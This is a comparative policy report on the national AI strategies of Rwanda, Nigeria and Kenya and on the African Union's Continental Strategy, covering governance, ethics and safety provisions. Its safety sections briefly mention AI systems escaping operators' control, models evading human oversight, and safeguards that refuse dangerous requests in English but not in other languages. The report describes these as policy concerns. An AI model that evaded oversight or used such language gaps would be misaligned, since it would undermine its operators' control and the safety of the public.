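# The national AI strategies of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya, 2023–2025

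## The four documents: who wrote them, when, and with what force

A national AI strategy is a public document that sets out what a government hopes to gain from artificial intelligence, which risks concern it, and which ministries and agencies should act over the next several years. Sixty-seven countries developed one between 2017 and 2023, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), hereafter the Continental Strategy. Most African governments started later. In mid-2024 the African Union listed only six of its 55 member states as having a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

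Rwanda's cabinet approved *The National AI Policy*, from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, on 20 April 2023. In August 2024 Nigeria released a draft for public comment, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*. The final version, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, followed in September 2025 from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a body under the same ministry. Kenya circulated a draft in January 2025, and its ICT ministry launched the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* on 27 March.

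| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | Main divisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda's policy | 20 April 2023 | ICT ministry, with cabinet approval | Six priority areas: skills and AI literacy; infrastructure and computing capacity; data; public-sector adoption; private-sector adoption; ethics guidelines |
| Continental Strategy | 18–19 July 2024 | African Union Executive Council | Five focus areas: benefits; risks; capabilities; cooperation; investment |
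| Nigeria's draft and final strategy | August 2024; September 2025 | Communications ministry and its agency NITDA | Five pillars: infrastructure; the AI ecosystem; adoption across sectors; responsible and ethical development; governance |
| Kenya's strategy | 27 March 2025 | ICT ministry | Three pillars (digital infrastructure; data; research and innovation) and four enablers (governance; talent; investment; ethics, equity and inclusion) |

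### What a strategy can oblige anyone to do

None of these texts is a statute. Ministers can order their staff and agencies to carry out a strategy, and they can cite it when they ask the treasury for money. They cannot use it to fine a company, create an offence or give a citizen grounds to sue. For that they need an act of parliament, or regulations that an agency issues under its existing statutory powers.

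Under Rwanda's policy, the ministry plans to register cloud service providers with the national cybersecurity agency "as required by law". The duty to register comes from the country's data protection law and would exist without the AI policy, which only adds a lead agency and a date. Nigeria's draft likewise lists the statutes the ministry relies on, including the Data Protection Act of 2023 and the Cybercrimes Act of 2015.

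A strategy can still affect outsiders indirectly, mainly through government purchasing. Rwanda's plan includes procurement guidelines for AI systems in the public sector. A vendor that ignores such guidelines breaks no law but may lose the government as a customer.

The three national texts differ in weight within government. Cabinet approval matters in Rwanda because the plan assigns work to the education ministry, the development board, the immigration service and the procurement authority, none of which answers to the ICT ministry. Kenya's text has a foreword from the ICT minister and acknowledgements from the ministry's senior civil servant. It also lists "developing a national AI policy" as a later milestone, so the strategy was evidently meant as a step towards a policy. Nigeria's draft had the least standing. It is marked "DRAFT" on every page, and its foreword page is blank. The final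 strategy is the ministry's settled position, so it is better evidence of what the Nigerian government intends.

The public copy of Rwanda's policy is a short summary of a longer document, to which the ministry refers readers for the full activities, indicators and stakeholders. The summary has 14 recommendations and a five-year timetable of activities, numbered up to 73, that starts in the financial year 2023/24. It names a lead institution for nearly every activity. Readers can use it to check whether Rwanda carried out its planned activities, but they cannot check spending against the plan because the summary gives no costs. The ministry lists a budget among the contents of the full plan.

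### Who wrote the national texts, and who helped

Rwanda's ICT ministry wrote its policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which also wrote the country's AI ethics guidelines. The ministry credits support from FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development agency GIZ; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI policy; and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, a technology policy centre in Kigali. It reports eight workshops with over 120 participants in total, eight stakeholder surveys and some interviews.

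In 2023 Nigeria's ministry announced that it would enlist leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world. Work on the strategy centred on a meeting the ministry held from 15 to 18 April 2024, where Nigerian and foreign experts developed the vision, goals, governance structures and roadmap in plenary and parallel sessions. In the draft the ministry thanks Lagos Business School, the non-profit Data Science Nigeria and several state bodies, but names no foreign funder among them.

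The final strategy's list of contributors has 151 entries. Many are from universities, Nigerian start-ups and public agencies, but 22, about one in seven, are staff of five foreign technology companies: Huawei (seven), Microsoft (five), Meta (five), Amazon (three) and Google (two). Any later Nigerian rules on AI would probably apply to these companies. The list does not record what each contributor argued for or whether the drafters accepted it, so it is evidence of access but not of influence.

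Kenya documented its process best. Participants in three large workshops set the direction and then elected a smaller working group, which met four times in person and twice online. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, led interviews with officials, focus groups, and town halls in county innovation hubs, and the drafters added an online public survey. They published a separate section of findings for each of these methods, so readers can compare the strategy with what people said. Finally, they presented the strategy at two validation workshops, one for the public sector and one for the wider AI community, and report that participants largely agreed with it.

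Kenya also relied most openly on foreign support. The ministry thanks Germany's development ministry and the European Union, which worked through a Digital Transformation Center that GIZ runs. It also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign office, but does not say how much support each provided.

### The Continental Strategy

The African Union took five years to go from a first request to an endorsed text, though the drafting was quick. In 2019 the ministers responsible for communication and ICT, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, asked member states to set up a working group on AI and study a common African position. The same ministerial committee approved a conceptual framework in November 2023. The Executive Council, made up of member states' foreign ministers, endorsed that framework in February 2024 and told the African Union Commission, the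 Union's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April and finished a text by June. UNESCO gave technical support and sat on the task force guiding the work.

Different websites date the African Union's adoption of the strategy to June, July or August 2024. The ICT ministers endorsed the text at an online meeting on 11–13 June. The Union announced this in a press release titled *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), which explains the June date. According to the last paragraphs of the release, however, the Executive Council still had to consider and adopt the text in July. The Council met in Accra on 18 and 19 July, and the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) records its endorsement. The August date is from the African Union's web page for the *Continental Artificial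 Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which is dated 9 August.

The African Union's Council approved the Continental Strategy during 18–19 July 2024, the dates the document carries, and probably on the 18th. The Union's infrastructure commissioner, Amani Abou-Zeid, told an interviewer on Friday 19 July that the Council had approved it "yesterday", as CGTN reported in *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024).

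The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities (infrastructure, skills, data and research), fostering cooperation, and stimulating investment. The main body lists six, because it treats governance as a separate area. These six contain fifteen action areas, ranging from governance rules and public-sector adoption to technical safety standards and partnerships abroad. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. Kenya's strategy and Nigeria's final strategy both fall within the first phase.

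The African Union asks its members to develop national AI strategies and governance mechanisms, declare AI a national priority, and raise domestic money for it. It also asks them to train AI specialists and keep them in Africa, promote start-ups, and develop regulatory instruments for the safety and security problems of advanced systems. In its July decisions, the Council only "endorses" the strategy and "requests" member states to support its implementation.

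The same decision says that it should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the Union. The Council used almost the same words five months earlier, in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), and they concern new costs and bodies at the Union, not the duties of its members. The Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, a treaty adopted in 2014, took until June 2023 to enter into force and binds the states that have ratified it. The Continental Strategy, by contrast, does not require ratification, and a state cannot be in breach of it.

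The Council also attached no money, and called on development banks, partners and the private sector to find the resources. At the same session it approved a 2025 budget of about $608 million for the whole Union, with member states' contributions capped at $200 million and international partners covering 58 per cent.

### Did it shape the national texts?

The Continental Strategy did not influence Rwanda's policy, which came 15 months earlier. If there was any influence, it was Rwanda's policy on the Continental Strategy. The Continental Strategy summarises Rwanda's policy in its annex as one of the six existing strategies, and advises other members to learn from countries that already have one.

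Nigeria's draft appeared about two weeks after the Accra meeting, too soon for a rewrite. The ministry could have followed the continental text while it was being prepared, because the Commission held its consultations in the same month as the Nigerian workshop, but there is little sign that it did. As models, the draft discusses a World Economic Forum template for a "minimum viable" strategy, a Boston Consulting Group scheme that draws on about 50 national strategies, UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness, and The Future Society's work on three earlier national strategies. It does not discuss an African Union strategy there. Earlier in the introduction, it mentions the Union as the parent of a development agency that expects AI to double Africa's growth rate by 2035.

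By September 2025 the ministry had had more than a year to take account of the continental text, but the final strategy's reference list suggests that it did little with that time. The last 44 entries do not include the Continental Strategy, and nearly all of them have an access date of 13 June 2024, the day the African ICT ministers closed the meeting that endorsed the Continental Strategy. The Nigerian strategy could have drawn on the continental text without listing it, but the access dates indicate that the Nigerian drafters had finished most of their reading before the Council met.

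That leaves Kenya, whose drafters do cite the Continental Strategy and began their work with a review of global and regional AI strategies. Kenya's choice of sectors also suggests some influence. Its strategy gives priority to agriculture, security, healthcare, education and public services, and all five have a counterpart among the six sectors in the summary of the continental text. Only two of Rwanda's five flagship sectors do, healthcare and agriculture. The overlap is weak evidence, though, because Kenyan officials would hardly have needed the African Union's advice to choose sectors such as agriculture and education.

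Similar headings are even weaker evidence. Rwanda's 2023 policy already had headings for infrastructure, data, skills and ethics before any continental text existed. The Boston Consulting Group scheme, which includes skills, regulation, investment and research, covers most of what Kenya's list adds.

The three governments also drew on many of the same people and organisations. GIZ supported both Rwanda's policy and Kenya's strategy. UNESCO helped produce the Continental Strategy, has four entries on Nigeria's list of contributors, and supplied the method for one of the readiness assessments in Kenya's text. The Future Society advised Rwanda, and Nigeria's drafters praised its approach. Nigeria's list also includes a contributor from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda. Canada's IDRC, which supported Kenya's strategy, funds African AI research that appears in both Nigeria's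 draft and the Continental Strategy. The link to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that issued an early set of AI principles, is looser. Rwanda's ministry planned to join the OECD's AI policy forum, and the African Union's drafters describe its principles.

Common advisers and templates therefore explain the similarities among the national texts better than the Continental Strategy does. The two explanations overlap in Kenya's case, because a drafter who borrowed from the Continental Strategy would also have borrowed partly from UNESCO. A better test is whether Kenya's strategy includes material that is in the Continental Strategy but not in the common templates. For example, the Continental Strategy devotes an action area to information integrity and media literacy, and none of Kenya's seven pillars and enablers corresponds to it.

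## What the texts say about governance and ethics

The Nigerian and Kenyan strategies both include transparency, accountability and inclusion among their guiding principles, and the African Union's list is similar. Readers can learn little about a government's plans from these principles, because almost nobody opposes them. The three governments differ more on who would check an AI system, under which rules, and with what power to stop it.

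| | Rwanda's policy | Nigeria's draft | Kenya's strategy | Continental Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in charge | Responsible AI Office in the ICT ministry; RURA for ethics | Ethics expert group to advise; independent regulator to enforce | No lead body named | National councils to steer; independent institutions to enforce |
| Planned rules | Ethics guidelines; AI procurement guidelines | National principles; ethics assessment before deployment | Soft regulation first, an AI Act later; ethical impact assessment | Existing laws first, then new rules for the gaps |
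| Who must follow them | Nobody by law | Not specified | Public bodies, for the impact assessment | Nobody; it advises member states |
| How success is measured | Number of companies and public institutions using the guidelines | Desired outcomes without numbers | Number of policies and laws; fall in reported incidents | Fifteen objectives for 2030 without numbers |

### Who would be in charge

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation planned to open its Responsible AI Office in the policy's first year. The office would coordinate other institutions, champion responsible AI in government and business, represent Rwanda abroad, and evaluate how well the policy was working, including the office's own work. It leads none of the seven activities in the ethics part of the plan; RURA leads six and the ministry leads one. The office's tasks include analysing tax relief for employers who retrain staff,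 and organising AI meet-ups. A separate Presidential Council on AI, made up of academics and industry leaders, would advise the government.

Rwanda's plan relies on AI ethics officers in other ministries. These would probably not be new posts, since the plan adds an ethics function to the existing chief digital office in each ministry and agency. This is cheap, and digital staff at least know which systems their ministry is buying. But the staff responsible for introducing new technology would also have to raise doubts about it.

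Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy proposed two new bodies in its draft strategy. An AI Ethics Expert Group, with members from academia, industry, government and civil society, would advise on ethical principles. A separate regulator would enforce ethical standards, mediate disputes and review particular uses of AI. As written, this is the strongest arrangement in the three strategies and the closest to the African Union's recommendation that independent institutions oversee AI, enforce standards and give people redress.

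Nigeria's National AI Strategy leaves the regulator's form, role and legal basis unclear. It describes the regulator both as an independent body and as a "cross-functional AI governance group", which sounds more like a committee of officials. The expert group would oversee deployment as well as advise on it, so its job overlaps with the regulator's. The strategy also does not identify a statute that would create the regulator, and without one the regulator could not overrule a company.

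The Government of Kenya lists 24 flagship projects under governance and ethics, but gives no lead body or deadline for any of them. It does suggest that the Commission on Administrative Justice, the national ombudsman, could handle complaints about AI. Buza and Taha (2026) note in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, a report that compares Nigeria with eight other African countries, that Kenya adopted an implementation roadmap alongside its strategy. That roadmap may contain some of the missing details.

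Rwanda has by far the most detailed plan, with 75 activities in the summary alone (numbered 1 to 73, with two numbers used twice). Nigeria's draft plan is the least detailed. Although the ministry convened its April 2024 workshop partly to write an implementation plan, the draft's implementation chapter has only four headings (coordination, milestones, monitoring and funding) with no text under them.

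### Planned rules, and who has to follow them

Rwanda's main instrument is RURA's *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the ministry, they address risks throughout the life of an AI system and set out considerations for trustworthy use. The policy's public summary includes none of the principles, so a company cannot learn from it what following the guidelines would involve.

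Accounts of the guidelines' status also differ. The ministry presented them as a completed part of the 2023 policy, but a UNESCO specialist quoted in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, said they were still awaiting publication. In June 2024 allAfrica reported that an official had described RURA's principles as a foundation for ethical AI development.

Most of RURA's other tasks are about keeping the guidelines useful. It would hold an annual forum to hear how companies and the public use them and what problems they have, and would issue a new version every three years. It would also bring together regulators from other sectors to discuss guidelines for each sector, and run regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials of a new product under a regulator's supervision. This is a sensible way to improve the guidelines, but they remain soft regulation, so RURA could not punish a company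 for ignoring them.

Nigeria's National AI Strategy includes a plan to write national ethical principles and suggests about ten candidates. Most, such as transparency, non-discrimination and technical robustness, are familiar from other countries, but "decoloniality" is not. In general, the word means undoing patterns of power left behind by colonial rule. Applied to AI, it usually concerns who owns the data and models, and whose languages and needs the developers had in mind. The strategy does not define the term in its list, but argues elsewhere that Nigerian-built systems would suit local conditions better than imported ones and would help rebalance power.

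Kenya's strategy contains a similar warning about "data colonialism", and the African Union's first guiding principle is "Local First". The idea is difficult to turn into a test. An assessor could ask whether a developer used Nigerian data, or whether a foreign supplier can take that data abroad, but Nigeria's draft contains no such criteria.

The draft's ethics assessment is more concrete. Officials or developers would use a standard tool to examine an AI project before deployment and again during its life. The draft does not specify which of them would carry out the assessment, whether it would be compulsory, or what would happen to a project that failed. It also proposes two overlapping sets of principles, one under ethics and one under governance, without saying which takes priority.

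Nigeria's final strategy probably keeps most of this, although the evidence is indirect:

- The draft has 32 numbered strategies, and Buza and Taha count 34 in the final version.
- They also report that the government still aims to set up a high-level ethics expert group.
- In the reference list that NITDA published with the final strategy, sources 43 to 65 fit the draft's citations one for one. If the drafters had rewritten those chapters with new evidence, the numbers would almost certainly have shifted.

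One clear change is the strategy's period, which moved from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029. The draft's details on the regulator and the assessment are weaker evidence of current policy than its general plan, because matching references do not show that the wording is the same.

The Government of Kenya is the most explicit about the order in which it would regulate AI. It would start with soft regulation, use sandboxes to learn what rules are needed, and revise existing laws on employment, intellectual property and computer misuse. It would write an AI Act only "as AI matures in Kenya". A good argument for this order is that a parliament that legislates early has to guess which systems people will use, and a law requiring technical audits achieves little in a country with few auditors.

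Kenya's strategy sets no date or condition for the second stage. It also calls the country's existing legal framework inadequate and warns that AI might develop faster than Kenya can govern it. If those assessments are right, an open-ended wait is hard to justify. A fixed review date would have kept most of the benefit of waiting.

Kenya's one exception to soft regulation is a mandatory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector. This matches the African Union's Continental Strategy well, which calls impact assessments, including UNESCO's, best practice for measuring how a system affects people and adds that assessors can consult the affected communities. Kenya's strategy does not specify a method or require consultation, and private companies would not have to carry out the assessment.

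The Continental Strategy also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, a proposal that none of the three governments took up. Each entry would identify the people a system may affect, record any incidents, and explain how to complain. Kenya plans a public repository of ethical AI use cases and good practice, but a register would have to include bad systems as well.

### A health ministry buys a triage tool

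To see how much protection these plans would give, suppose a national health ministry buys a triage tool that reads patients' symptoms and vital signs and ranks who should see a doctor first. The tool might rank some patients too low because their language or illness was rare in the developer's data.

| Country | Check on the tool | Binding? | In place when the text came out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
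| Rwanda | Data protection law | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | RURA's ethics guidelines | No | Written, but publication unclear |
| Rwanda | AI procurement guidelines | Not specified | No |
| Rwanda | Sandbox trial | No | No |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | Data protection impact assessment and testing | Yes, for high-risk uses | Not for the draft; took effect in the month of the final strategy |
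| Nigeria | NITDA clearance of the purchase | Yes, from 10 million naira | Not for the draft; yes for the final strategy |
| Nigeria | Ethics assessment before deployment | Not specified | No |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Ethical impact assessment | Yes, once established | No |
| Kenya | Safety audit against local standards | Not specified | No |
| Kenya | Channel for patients' complaints | Not applicable | No |

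In all three countries, a data protection law was the only binding check in the table that existed when the government first published its text. These laws restrict what the ministry and its supplier can do with patient records, but they were not written for testing whether a triage tool ranks patients correctly.

**Rwanda.** In April 2023 the health ministry would have had to comply with the 2021 law on personal data and privacy, which the national cybersecurity agency supervises, but it could have bought the tool without any AI-specific check. The planned procurement guidelines would have helped most, because buyers would use them before signing a contract, when the ministry can still demand test results or decline to buy. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation planned to train procurement staff to use the guidelines to evaluate AI tools. The World Economic Forum lists guidance on AI procurement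 among the tasks of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, so a body outside government would help write the rules for government buyers.

**Nigeria.** Binding checks became much stronger between the draft and the final strategy, but they did not come from the AI strategy itself. Buza and Taha explain that the Data Protection Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, to ask for a human to intervene, and to contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", the ministry could argue that the right does not apply in a hospital where a nurse confirms each ranking, even if the nurse is too busy to disagree with the software.

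A directive implementing the Act closes part of this gap. Since September 2025 it has required a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, including profiling. Organisations that deploy AI must also test it in a low-risk setting first, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. These requirements are similar to the ethics assessment in the draft, but they are legally binding.

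The triage tool would probably also need NITDA's approval. Since February 2025, federal institutions have needed this approval before buying AI-enabled IT systems worth 10 million naira or more, so a hospital run by one of Nigeria's states could fall outside the rule. The approval would not necessarily involve a check on medical accuracy.

**Kenya.** The Data Protection Act of 2019 regulates automated decision-making, according to the UNESCO assessment that the Government of Kenya cites. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024, but had not finalised it when the strategy came out. The planned impact assessment would be the most useful addition, because it would apply to this kind of purchase and could cover harms other than misuse of data.

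The duty would need a cabinet instruction or a regulation to become mandatory. A national instruction might not reach the counties, which run most of Kenya's public hospitals. Patients who were harmed could complain through the new channel once it opened, an option that neither Rwanda's summary nor Nigeria's draft clearly offers. Nigeria's proposed regulator would mediate disputes, but the draft does not explain whether a patient could bring one.

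None of the three plans specifically requires anyone to show that a medical AI tool works before a hospital uses it. The African Union lists regulatory approval of AI as a medical device and standards for public procurement among the gaps that governments may need to fill. Kenya's planned audits and sector standards could eventually cover triage tools, as could the sector guidelines that Rwanda's regulators were to discuss, but the medical provisions would still have to be written.

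### How each government would measure success

Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy says in its introduction that a national strategy needs "accountable indicators" and "measurable objectives", but it provides neither for ethics or governance. Its outcomes there include a "well-respected" expert group and a "well-functioning" regulator, which are too vague for anyone to show that the government has missed them. The strategy does set numerical targets elsewhere, such as giving at least 70% of young workers AI-related skills and cutting unemployment by five percentage points.

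Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation would count the companies that use RURA's guidelines to evaluate AI products, and the government institutions that use them for any purpose. An official could collect both figures with a survey, but "using" is too broad a term. A health ministry that attached the guidelines to a tender for a triage tool without reading them would count the same as one that rejected a tool because of them. The summary also gives no starting figure or target.

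Under another of Rwanda's indicators, the ministry would count the AI systems that government bodies adopt, so buying the triage tool would improve the score whether or not anyone had checked it. It would be better to count completed assessments and how many of them led the buyer to change or reject a system.

Kenya's governance indicators mostly count documents, such as policies implemented, standards adopted and laws enacted. Its main ethics indicator, a reduction in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI behaviour, is more ambitious because it concerns harm. Under the same objective, the government would create a new channel for citizens to report their concerns.

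These two plans conflict. Suppose AI systems cause 200 incidents in a year and people report 10 of them. The government then opens its complaints channel and advertises it well, and the next year people report 45 of 150 incidents. Harm has fallen by a quarter, but the indicator has more than quadrupled. The score would have been better if nobody had heard of the channel, or if officials had discouraged complaints. Growth in AI use would also raise the count, even if each system became safer.

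Another problem is the strategy's choice of data breaches and privacy violations as examples of incidents. Neither is specific to AI, and neither covers a patient whom the software wrongly sent to the back of the queue.

Kenya could fix most of this while still measuring harm. For the first few years, it could treat a rise in reports as a sign that the reporting channel works, and judge the responsible body by how many complaints it resolves and how quickly. Once reporting had stabilised, a fall in serious incidents per system in use would suggest that harm was falling. Calculating that rate requires a count of the systems in use, which is another reason to keep the kind of public register that the African Union recommends.

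## What the texts say about safety and severe risks

"Safety" can refer to several kinds of AI risk. One is harm to individuals from bias, privacy violations or faulty outputs, such as a health ministry's triage tool ranking a sick patient too low. Another is security, which includes criminals breaking into the tool or using a similar model to spread false medical advice. Researchers who study the most capable AI systems also use the word for the risk that such a system could act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop (loss of control), or help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.

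| Meaning of safety | Rwanda's policy | Nigeria's draft | Kenya's strategy | Continental Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to individuals | Main meaning; left to the ethics guidelines | Accuracy, privacy, transparency, bias | Safety standards and audits | Impact assessments for women and vulnerable groups |
| Security | Compliance audits of cloud providers | Cybersecurity, misinformation | Task force on AI-specific threats | Main meaning |
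| Loss of control or catastrophe | Absent from the 14 recommendations | Named but not explained | Not named; the planned institute could cover it | Research on long-term risks; conflict escalation by military AI |

Rwanda's national AI policy has the least on safety. The policy, from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, mentions safety in only one recommendation, which calls for "ethical and safety precautions" so that AI does not harm citizens. These precautions are RURA's guidelines and the annual forum and ethics officers that support them. Neither the recommendations nor the policy's brief description of the guidelines includes a technical safety requirement, such as a minimum accuracy or a test against attack before deployment. This is partly because Rwanda's cabinet approved the policy less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

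### Nigeria's list of 25 risks

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy listed 25 risk factors in its draft strategy and sorted them into economic, ethical, societal and AI-model risks. Most are familiar, such as job displacement, privacy concerns and poor model accuracy. The list also includes "existential risks", an AI arms race, "goal alignment risk" and "value alignment risk". In AI safety research, an existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want. The ministry did not define these terms or explain how goal alignment differs from value alignment.

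Much of the list comes from management consultancies. Eleven of the 25 factors match examples that the drafters took from PwC or from a KPMG survey of executives, and "unintended consequences" is the subject of a McKinsey catalogue they also cite. This probably explains why the list includes "unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment), which is a business problem rather than a danger to the public. Neither fairness nor bias is among the 25, although the KPMG executives named fairness as a risk and the ministry treats bias as one of four main factors in assessing AI risk.

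The strategy plots the factors on a grid, with probability and impact each on a scale from 0 to 5. It does not explain who chose the scores or on what evidence. Grids like this work well enough for ordinary project risks but badly for catastrophes. If officials gave widespread job losses a 4 for both probability and impact, and multiplied the scores as risk managers often do, job losses would score 16. A disaster with a probability of 1 and an impact of 5 would score only 5, even if it could kill millions of people, because the impact scale stops at 5.

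The ministry recommends testing, monitoring, human oversight and regular audits for AI systems in general, but gives no mitigations for the 25 factors individually. It also plans a national risk management framework with protocols for safety and security. One of the eight working groups at its April 2024 workshop covered safety and regulation. In the draft's conclusion, the ministry explains how the other seven groups' goals fed into the strategy, but the safety and regulation group appears only in the accompanying chart.

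The draft also has a six-row risk register, which does include mitigations. A quick reader could take it for the response to the 25 factors, but it covers what might make the strategy itself fail:

| Risk to the strategy | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Example of a planned response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding shortfall | Medium | High | High | Public-private partnerships |
| Lack of skilled workforce | Medium | High | High | University degrees in AI |
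| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme | Ethics principles; campaigns to promote trust |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High | Encryption and access controls |
| Slow adoption by the private sector | Medium | Medium | Medium | Tax incentives |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High | Continuous monitoring of AI trends |

The ministry defines "ethical concerns", its only extreme risk, as public distrust caused by problems such as bias and privacy violations. A campaign to promote trust could therefore reduce this risk while a biased system stayed in use. The ministry's other responses, ethics principles and clearer regulation, would do more for the people affected. Elsewhere in the draft, the ministry similarly describes job displacement, bias and privacy as threats to AI's development in Nigeria.

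### The NIST framework

For a method, the ministry turned to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The draft names the framework's four functions without explaining them. A hospital with a triage tool could apply them like this:

- Govern: the hospital decides who is responsible for the tool, what level of error it will accept, and who can switch the tool off.
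- Map: staff write down what the tool is for, which patients it will affect, and how it could fail. They might notice that the developer had little data from Hausa speakers.
- Measure: they test the tool against doctors' judgements, separately for each language group, and keep testing once it is in use.
- Manage: they decide what to do about the problems they found, starting with the worst. They could ask for a fix, limit the tool to some patients, or stop using it.

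Governing continues throughout, and the hospital would repeat the other steps whenever the tool or its use changed.

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, but the risk chapter of Nigeria's draft lists only six. It leaves out "safe", which for NIST means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The omission was probably an oversight. The draft also changes NIST's "harmful bias managed" to "zero negative biases", a standard that no system could meet.

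NIST's framework is voluntary and mainly for organisations that build or use AI. It is more useful to a hospital than to a government worried about existential risk. A hospital can measure a triage tool's errors, but it can't tell whether a foreign company's next model will escape its developers' control, and could do little about it.

Nigeria's final strategy probably has a risk chapter similar to the draft's. The draft's citations continue to match the reference list from NITDA through sources 66 to 72, which include PwC, NIST, KPMG and McKinsey. Buza and Taha confirm that the final text refers to the NIST framework. The OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), describes a planned framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, which nearly match the draft's four categories. These sources don't show whether the final strategy still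 lists "existential risks".

### Kenya's planned safety institute

Kenya's national AI strategy devotes less text to what might go wrong than to how to check for it. Its introduction warns of automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, all of which are deliberate misuse. The government plans to write local ethical and safety standards, enforce them through conformity assessments, safety audits and technical regulations, and develop a national AI risk and safety institute.

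In a conformity assessment, an assessor tests a product against a standards body's written requirements, and a supplier whose product passes can show buyers a certificate. A Kenyan standard for triage tools could, for instance, limit the share of urgent cases that a tool ranks too low, with a separate limit for Kiswahili speakers. A hospital would learn much more from such a certificate than from a supplier's promise to follow ethical principles.

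Because the indicator here again counts documents, Kenya could report success without completing an audit or opening the institute.

Kenya's security plans are more specific. A task force of government and outside members, based in a proposed national cybersecurity operations centre, would respond to AI-specific threats, and critical sectors would get systems to detect them. The targets are a 100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits and effective resolution of the threats found. A perfect pass rate is a poor target because the easiest way to reach it is to set easy audits. Kenya also plans to work with global technology companies against AI-driven disinformation. It needs their help, but some of them own the platforms that spread disinformation or the models that produce it.

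The strategy gives the institute a single line, with no mandate, budget or opening date. The institute probably did not exist by July 2026. Buza and Taha's survey of AI institutions in nine African countries runs to that month, and its only entries for Kenya are bodies proposed in a bill. The survey is an overview, so it could have missed a small unit inside a ministry, but it would probably have included a working national institute.

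Although Kenya has no AI safety institute, it became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, alongside eight other countries and the European Union. It was the only African member, and it joined four months before its strategy proposed an institute of its own. In 2025 the network published joint tests of how well language models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Kiswahili. These tests are useful to Kenya because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But without an institute, Kenya has few people to run such tests at home or to turn the results into rules for Kenyan buyers.

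### The Continental Strategy on security and military AI

The African Union's text has a full section on safety and security, but it is mostly about security. It describes a safe and secure system as one that unauthorised people cannot access, that suffers no data breaches, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach that does happen. This description doesn't cover errors in a system's output, so a triage tool could meet it and still give patients the wrong priority.

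The list of threats in that section is broader, covering digital risks such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, political risks such as synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical risks as generative AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The African Union took these headings from an annex to a British government paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The main British paper also discusses loss of control, which the African Union's list does not cover.

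The Continental Strategy covers military AI in much more depth than the national plans do. It raises the issue of autonomous weapons and describes how AI could escalate a conflict. One state's system could wrongly predict an attack, leading that state to move troops to its border. If the neighbour's system classifies this as preparation for war, the neighbour might move troops too, which would seem to confirm the original prediction. The working group for Kenya's strategy included an army major from the defence ministry, but none of that strategy's flagship projects deals with military AI.

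The African Union proposes three main responses:

- an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security;
- an annual conference on AI safety and security in Africa;
- a centre of excellence to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems and critical infrastructure.

It also asks its Commission for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, which could include loss of control, although the text doesn't mention it. A shared centre makes sense, since few African governments could staff a good testing institute alone. But progress seems slow. According to Buza and Taha, the Union's Peace and Security Council was still just suggesting an African centre of excellence on AI in April 2026.

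### Commitments at Bletchley and Seoul

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have agreed to more on AI safety at international summits than they wrote into their national strategies. All three signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit in November 2023 and the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. No other African country signed either.

According to Buza and Taha, governments at Bletchley committed to identifying risks together, supporting safety research and sharing information on frontier AI. Under the more specific Seoul text, signatories would work with companies, researchers and civil society on shared thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight or help develop biological or chemical weapons. Neither text is legally binding.

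Rwanda's policy came out seven months before the Bletchley summit, so it could not have included these commitments. Its ministry planned to join global forums on AI, but the ones it listed, such as UNESCO and the OECD, were not specifically about severe risks.

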